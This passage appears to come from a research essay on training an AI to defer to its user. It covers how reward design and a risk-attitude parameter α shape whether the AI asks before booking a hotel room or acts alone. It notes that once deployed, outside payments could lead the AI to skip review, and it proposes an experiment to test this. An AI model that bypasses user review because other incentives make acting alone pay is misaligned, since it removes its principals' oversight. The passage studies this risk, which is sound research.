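Asking is better at both values of α, because it earns the higher average reward and the payments adjust to match. The developer could also lower the reward for asking to 0.4 without changing α, and the AI would then learn to act alone. During training, deferral would therefore not depend on the AI's risk attitude, and the developer could adjust it separately.

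This would hold only while the payments follow the formula. Once the AI is at work, other people may offer it money on other terms, and its α will again affect whether it submits to review. The method also needs rewards with more than two possible values. If the AI can only succeed or fail, the best policy is to make success as likely as possible, so training can't distinguish a cautious AI from a bold one.

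The first hotel example would make a simple test of whether the separation lasts. Researchers could train versions of a model at different values of α and let each book the room or ask the user first. In theory, every version should ask when asking is free, but at a charge of $12 a risk-neutral version should book and a version with α = 0.01 should ask. If the versions differed when asking was free, the training would have changed something besides their risk attitude. If they ranked gambles differently but asked equally often at $12, their readiness to ask would have become independent of their risk attitude, at least at that charge.
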